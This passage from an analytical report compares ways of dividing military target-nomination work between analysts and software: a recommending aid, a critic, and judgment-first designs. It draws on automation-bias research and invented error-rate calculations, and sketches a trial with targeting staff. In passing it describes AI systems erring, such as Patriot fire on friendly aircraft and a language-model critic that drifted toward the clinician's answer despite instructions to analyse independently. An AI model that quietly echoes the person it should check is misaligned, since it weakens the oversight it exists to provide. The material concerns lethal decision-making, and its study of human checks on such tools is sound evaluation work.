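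Results with the aid cannot replace such tests. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that scores on logic puzzles with AI available overestimated how well people who had requested help would do alone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a board-game experiment in which people with higher assisted scores tended to have lower unassisted ones (a correlation of −0.31).

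One measure, showing people how much they rely on an assistant, has been tested in a randomized experiment. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, studied 704 people practising fractions, most of whom had an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between exercises, some participants saw how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. This feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a complete answer and raised the odds of success on a later unaided test by about 50%. Awarding more points for using less help had no detectable effect on either outcome.

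A critic that can supply a replacement on request could give analysts the same kind of feedback, such as how many of their last 50 nominations started from the software's version. The fractions test followed a single practice session, so a command that adopted this feedback would still need the periodic tests to find out whether it works over months.

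## Choosing and testing a design for target nomination

The argument for giving targeting staff a critic instead of a recommending aid has four premises:

1. Some nominations contain flaws that are rare and hard to see.
2. A recommendation shown early makes people search less carefully for those flaws.
3. People who commit to their own answer first search more carefully.
4. A critic then catches some of the flaws they still miss.

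If all four premises are true, fewer flawed nominations should get through with a critic. But there are serious objections to each, and none of the supporting experiments tested serving targeting staff.

### Errors that people make without software

The strikes on the hospital in Kunduz and the school in Minab show that rare, hidden errors happen, but they are also evidence against human nominators. At Kunduz the crew picked the wrong building, and at Minab the wrong classification was older than the software. The first premise supports having some check on nominations but does not show who should propose them.

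People can also overrule software that is right. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite this as a case of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting software in favour of one's own judgment. They write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

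In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) blames the display for the controllers' belief that the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. The screen did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing, so they had to work that out during combat. If Cummings is right, telling the crew to trust the software more would not have helped, because they had misread it. A critic that compared the crew's belief with the recorded altitudes might have helped, and that check needs only subtraction.

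### Wrong advice and better software

Like the flight-planning and icing experiments, a 1992 study of pilots in a simulated engine fire, described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), supports the second premise. An automated checklist wrongly advised some pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

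*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a similar result from 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced readers. These figures don't include unaided reading, so part of the gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions.

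Military training may reduce the effect. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm better matched the quality of its advice than the public's did. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the reason. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may be more careful than the rest.

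The more serious objection is that software may soon make fewer errors than people, in which case a less careful search will matter less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. Better software could therefore lose some of its advantage because people check it less. But if it made ten flawed proposals in 1,000 (an invented figure), at most ten could get through even if nobody checked.

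Some objections to software that nominates targets would remain even then. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that such software lets people hand over the moral and legal burden of deciding who might die, whereas software that processes intelligence may leave that decision with them. Cummings similarly warns that an interface can be a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. A commander who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths would choose the design with the lower error rate, but one who accepts these arguments could prefer human nominators even if they made somewhat more mistakes.

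### People who commit first and then give way

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) directly supports the third premise. Trainee teachers read 12 classroom scenarios, six with sound AI advice and six with misleading advice, and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. When the advice was misleading, the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason were 1.9 times as high among people who had recorded an answer before seeing it. When the advice was sound, their odds were 18% lower, but the interval ran from 40% lower to 13% higher, so this could be a real reduction or due to chance.

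The main objection is that people often abandon a correct first answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then asked which symbol had gone with one of the images. After participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

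When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In those cases, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. However, participants could check it only against their memory, whereas an analyst who disagrees with software can reopen the folder.

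People also defer to human advisers. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) asked 62 military cadets to choose between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. The dilemma has no agreed answer, so these changes were not errors, but the similar rates suggest that a senior officer's opinion could sway an analyst as much as software does.

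When the software is usually right, it may hardly matter whether people see its advice before or after they answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it, up from 75% on their own. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI scored 87% alone, so the trial reveals little about how people respond to a poor adviser. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites one study that found no difference in accuracy between the two orders, and others in which answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice.

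Making people commit first also leaves them without help while they decide, as *Beyond Recommendations* points out. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", a possible remedy that resembles the hypothesis-driven support in Benk and Miller's word task. An analyst who suspects that a building is a workshop could ask the software for all the evidence for and against that, then decide what to nominate.

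### Critics that make the same mistake

The blood-bank experiments support the fourth premise, but a critic cannot correct a mistake that it shares with the person. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, measured how often this happens. They asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Each participant judged one set of pairs without AI, one with the AI's answer always visible, and one in which the AI's answer appeared only if it contradicted the participant's recorded answer.

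People did better with either recommendations or critiques than without AI, and the two kinds of help did not differ significantly overall. But when the AI was wrong, people using the critiquing system also gave a wrong first answer in 26% of cases, so no warning appeared. Including the cases in which they gave up a right answer, they ended up wrong about 38% of the time, compared with about 28% when they could see the AI's answer from the start.

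Kokje and colleagues note that the contradiction-only version did better once they excluded the shared mistakes. However, this kind of critic is useless against shared mistakes, which could be more common in targeting, where the analyst and the software may both rely on the same outdated database entry.

A critic built on a language model may also drift towards the person's answer. When clinicians in the diagnosis trial answered first, all three of their proposed diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. *From Tool to Teammate*, a preprint of the same trial, reports that the model had been instructed to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answer. It would be safer for the software to give the model the analyst's assessment only after the model has recorded its own.

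The remaining objection is that critiquing cannot keep up with volume. At a hypothetical 30 minutes per nomination, building 37,000 nominations by hand would take 18,500 hours, three times as long as verifying software's proposals. But a higher volume can also produce more errors, even at a lower error rate. If software made two errors per 100 nominations and people made four, 1,000 nominations by software would contain 20 errors, while 200 by people would contain eight. With fewer nominations, however, the force strikes fewer valid targets, or strikes them later.

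### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose that staff are considering a walled compound where trucks come and go. They could divide the work with software in four ways.

In a *single proposal*, software labels the compound a weapons cache and a reviewer accepts or rejects the label. In *critique*, an analyst studies the compound and nominates it, and software then checks the nomination for faults. In *proposal with critic*, software makes the nomination, a separate program generates objections to it, and the reviewer sees both. In *judgment first*, the analyst writes a brief judgment such as "probably a garage" before seeing the software's label.

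| Workflow | Staff minutes per nomination (invented) | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Single proposal | 10 | The reviewer looks for evidence against the label |
| Critique | 31 | Staff heed the alerts that are right |
| Proposal with critic | 10, plus 5 per alert | The critic uses evidence that the first program lacked |
| Judgment first | 11 | The analyst keeps a correct judgment when the software disagrees |

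Jovchevski and colleagues suggest two tools that would slow down users of recommendation software and make them reflect. One, which they call "defeaters", is similar to the objections in a proposal-with-critic design. In philosophy, a defeater is a reason to give up or doubt a belief.

The rules for using the software can change one workflow into another. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis and finds that the Army's training and procedures favoured the machine's judgment, while the Navy's favoured the crew's. If a command chooses a judgment-first workflow, the software should therefore withhold its label until the analyst has written something, because busy staff will otherwise probably look at the label first.

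### How many of 40 flaws get through

Consider once more the invented campaign of 1,000 nominations, and assume at first that people and software each produce 40 flawed ones. With a single proposal, the number of flaws that pass depends on the share that the reviewer rejects. With critique, it depends on the share that the critic catches and the share of those alerts that staff heed:

flaws passed = flaws made × (1 − share caught × share heeded).

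The last column of the table raises the human error rate to 60 flaws and leaves the software's at 40.

| Workflow | Invented rates | Flaws passed if people make 40 | Flaws passed if people make 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proposal | Reviewer rejects 60% of flaws | 16 | 16 |
| Single proposal | Reviewer rejects 20% of flaws | 32 | 32 |
| Critique | Critic catches 80%, staff heed half | 24 | 36 |
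| Critique | Critic catches 80%, staff heed 90% | 11 | 17 |

When people and software make the same number of mistakes, critiquing with attentive staff outperforms the other designs. But if staff ignore half the correct alerts, it does worse than a single proposal checked by a careful reviewer. A command that buys a critiquing system and does not control its false alarms could therefore end up worse off than one that trains its reviewers well.

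When people make 60 flaws, the ranking reverses, with the careful reviewer letting 16 flaws through and the attentive critic's users letting 17 through. The two designs tie at about 57 human flaws (16 / 0.28), and their less careful versions tie at about 53 (32 / 0.6). In these examples, critique therefore lets fewer flaws through as long as human nominators err no more than about a third to two-fifths more often than the software, but not if they err 50% more often.

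Better software further strengthens the case for recommending. If it made only ten flawed proposals in 1,000, the careless reviewer would let eight through, fewer than the 11 under the best version of critique. Its errors could still do more harm in a single day if they happened at the same time. For example, a program that mistook one style of school for barracks would repeat the mistake at every such school.

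The other two workflows are harder to estimate. With a proposal and critic, 24 of the 40 flaws would pass if the critic caught 80% and the reviewer heeded half of its warnings. If the critic used the same database as the first program and caught only 30%, 34 would pass. Both estimates leave out any flaws the reviewer found alone. For judgment first, the face-matching experiment gives a rough guide. When the AI was wrong, people's first answer contradicted it in 74% of cases, and they kept their answer in 84% of those. At those rates, 15 flaws would pass. At the rates from Holbrook's first experiment, in which people had only their memories, about 28 would pass.

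### A fixed site with weeks to prepare

Critiquing works best for fixed sites, where staff have weeks and the extra time per nomination matters little. But an analyst usually starts from an existing database record, and a record that classes the site as a military compound acts as an early recommendation, even though no AI produced it. The analyst is then in much the same position as the pilots who saw the computer's route first. Staff could hide the classification until the analyst has recorded what recent images show. If the images show a playground and the record lists a barracks, staff can see the conflict before anyone has argued for a strike.

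Software can still help find sites that nobody has considered. It could list places for analysts to examine without classifying them.

### A moving target with minutes to decide

When a target will be in view for only a few minutes, staff cannot build a full nomination, so the system can either give them a single proposal or have them judge first. Some deadlines are too short for either. Cummings writes that Patriot crews in the Iraq war had ten seconds to veto the system's solution, and that the system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors by people who had no time to check are misuse of the system, not automation bias, and that no interface or operator training would correct them.

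Evidence from emergency medicine is more encouraging for decisions made within minutes. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 doctors and other clinicians had limited time to choose treatment for 12 simulated patients with serious injuries. They decided better with a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than with no aid, although some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but the results also did not differ significantly from those with the summary and recommendation together.

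The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already made up their minds. The better-performing version therefore worked much like a judgment-first design, and it did not slow people down.

Other experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues review suggest that the order matters more under time pressure. People with less time were more likely to stick with whichever came first, the software's prediction or their own answer. Committing to their own answer first would then protect staff from a wrong label but also make them more likely to reject a right one. In one of the experiments, showing the recommendation first made people faster and about equally accurate. None of those participants were experts.

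The mobile launcher is in view for 12 minutes. If an analyst spent the first minute writing down what it appears to be, staff would still have about ten minutes to resolve any disagreement with the software's label. If they could not resolve it, they should hold fire by default unless troops are in immediate danger.

### Thousands of nominations from software

When software has already produced a long list of nominations, staff have not committed to answers of their own, and asking them to rebuild every nomination would defeat the purpose. A proposal with a critic is the practical choice, provided the critic searches sources the first program did not use.

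Staff should also assess a random sample of nominated sites without seeing the software's labels. If they checked 400 and found 16 flawed nominations, the software's error rate would probably be between 2% and 6%. At 30 minutes each, this would take 200 hours. A sample of 100 with four flawed nominations would give a range from about 1% to 10%, which is too wide to show whether the software makes fewer errors than people do. Neither sample would reveal errors that staff and software both make. The commander can then limit the list to what reviewers have time to verify.

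### A trial with targeting staff

A trial could measure most of the invented rates used in the calculations above. The participants should be experienced analysts, because novices and experts respond differently to wrong advice. Layton and colleagues have already tested working staff, repeating the flight-planning experiment with 27 airline dispatchers.

Each participant would receive the reports and images for a set of sites and decide which to nominate. The organisers would draw most cases from old folders where later evidence has established what the site was, and would add flaws to some of them. These should include flaws that the critic's rules cover, flaws that no rule covers, and flaws caused by an incorrect record that the software also uses. Without the last two kinds, the trial would overstate how well the critic performs.

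Yan's experiment offers a useful method for preparing the cases. It had seven experts rate each scenario and piloted the scenarios before the main study. For each scenario, half of the participants who had AI received sound advice and the other half received misleading advice, so a difficult scenario could not distort the comparison.

One group should work with no aid, which the blood-bank comparison of the two designs lacked. The other groups would use the workflows under test, and the organisers would record three results for everyone:

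- the share of flawed sites they nominated
- the share of sound sites they rejected, since a group that rejected everything would pass no flaws
- the time they took, including the time spent on alerts

The organisers should also log which documents each person opened. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway. Better search tools might help with weak automation bias but probably not with strong automation bias.

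The number of people depends on the size of the difference the trial should detect. Suppose one hard case per person, which 10% of one group and 40% of another get wrong. These are the proportions from the storm case in which Layton and colleagues gave pilots a bad route. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.4 − 0.1)² ≈ 32 people,

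where 0.25 is the average of the two proportions. Fisher's exact test, which is stricter, needs about 38. With ten people per group, as in the flight-planning study, that test would detect the difference only about 15% of the time.

Testing all four workflows and a no-aid group would take about 160 experienced analysts, which may be more than a command can spare. A first trial with 96 could compare no aid, a single proposal and critique.

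Giving each person several flawed folders would help, but less than the number of folders suggests, because someone who is careful with one folder tends to be careful with the others. Suppose each person judges eight flawed folders and the correlation between one person's results on different folders is 0.2 (an invented value). The eight folders then provide as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.2), or about 3.3, independent ones. With 32 people per group, that would be enough to detect a difference between rates of 20% and 40%.

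The share of flawed cases is harder to get right. If it matched the 4% in the invented campaign, each person would need 200 folders, or 100 hours, to see eight flaws. Using 40 folders would take only 20 hours, but one in five would be flawed, which would probably make participants more suspicious than they are at work. The organisers could begin with sound cases and correct proposals, as the mammography study did, to give participants some reason to trust the software.

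The trial might find that critique lets through ten fewer flawed nominations per 1,000 than a single proposal does, but rejects 30 more sound targets and takes 340 more hours. Whether that trade is worthwhile is not a statistical question, so before anyone sees the results, the commander should state how many sound targets and staff hours they would give up to avoid approving one flawed nomination.
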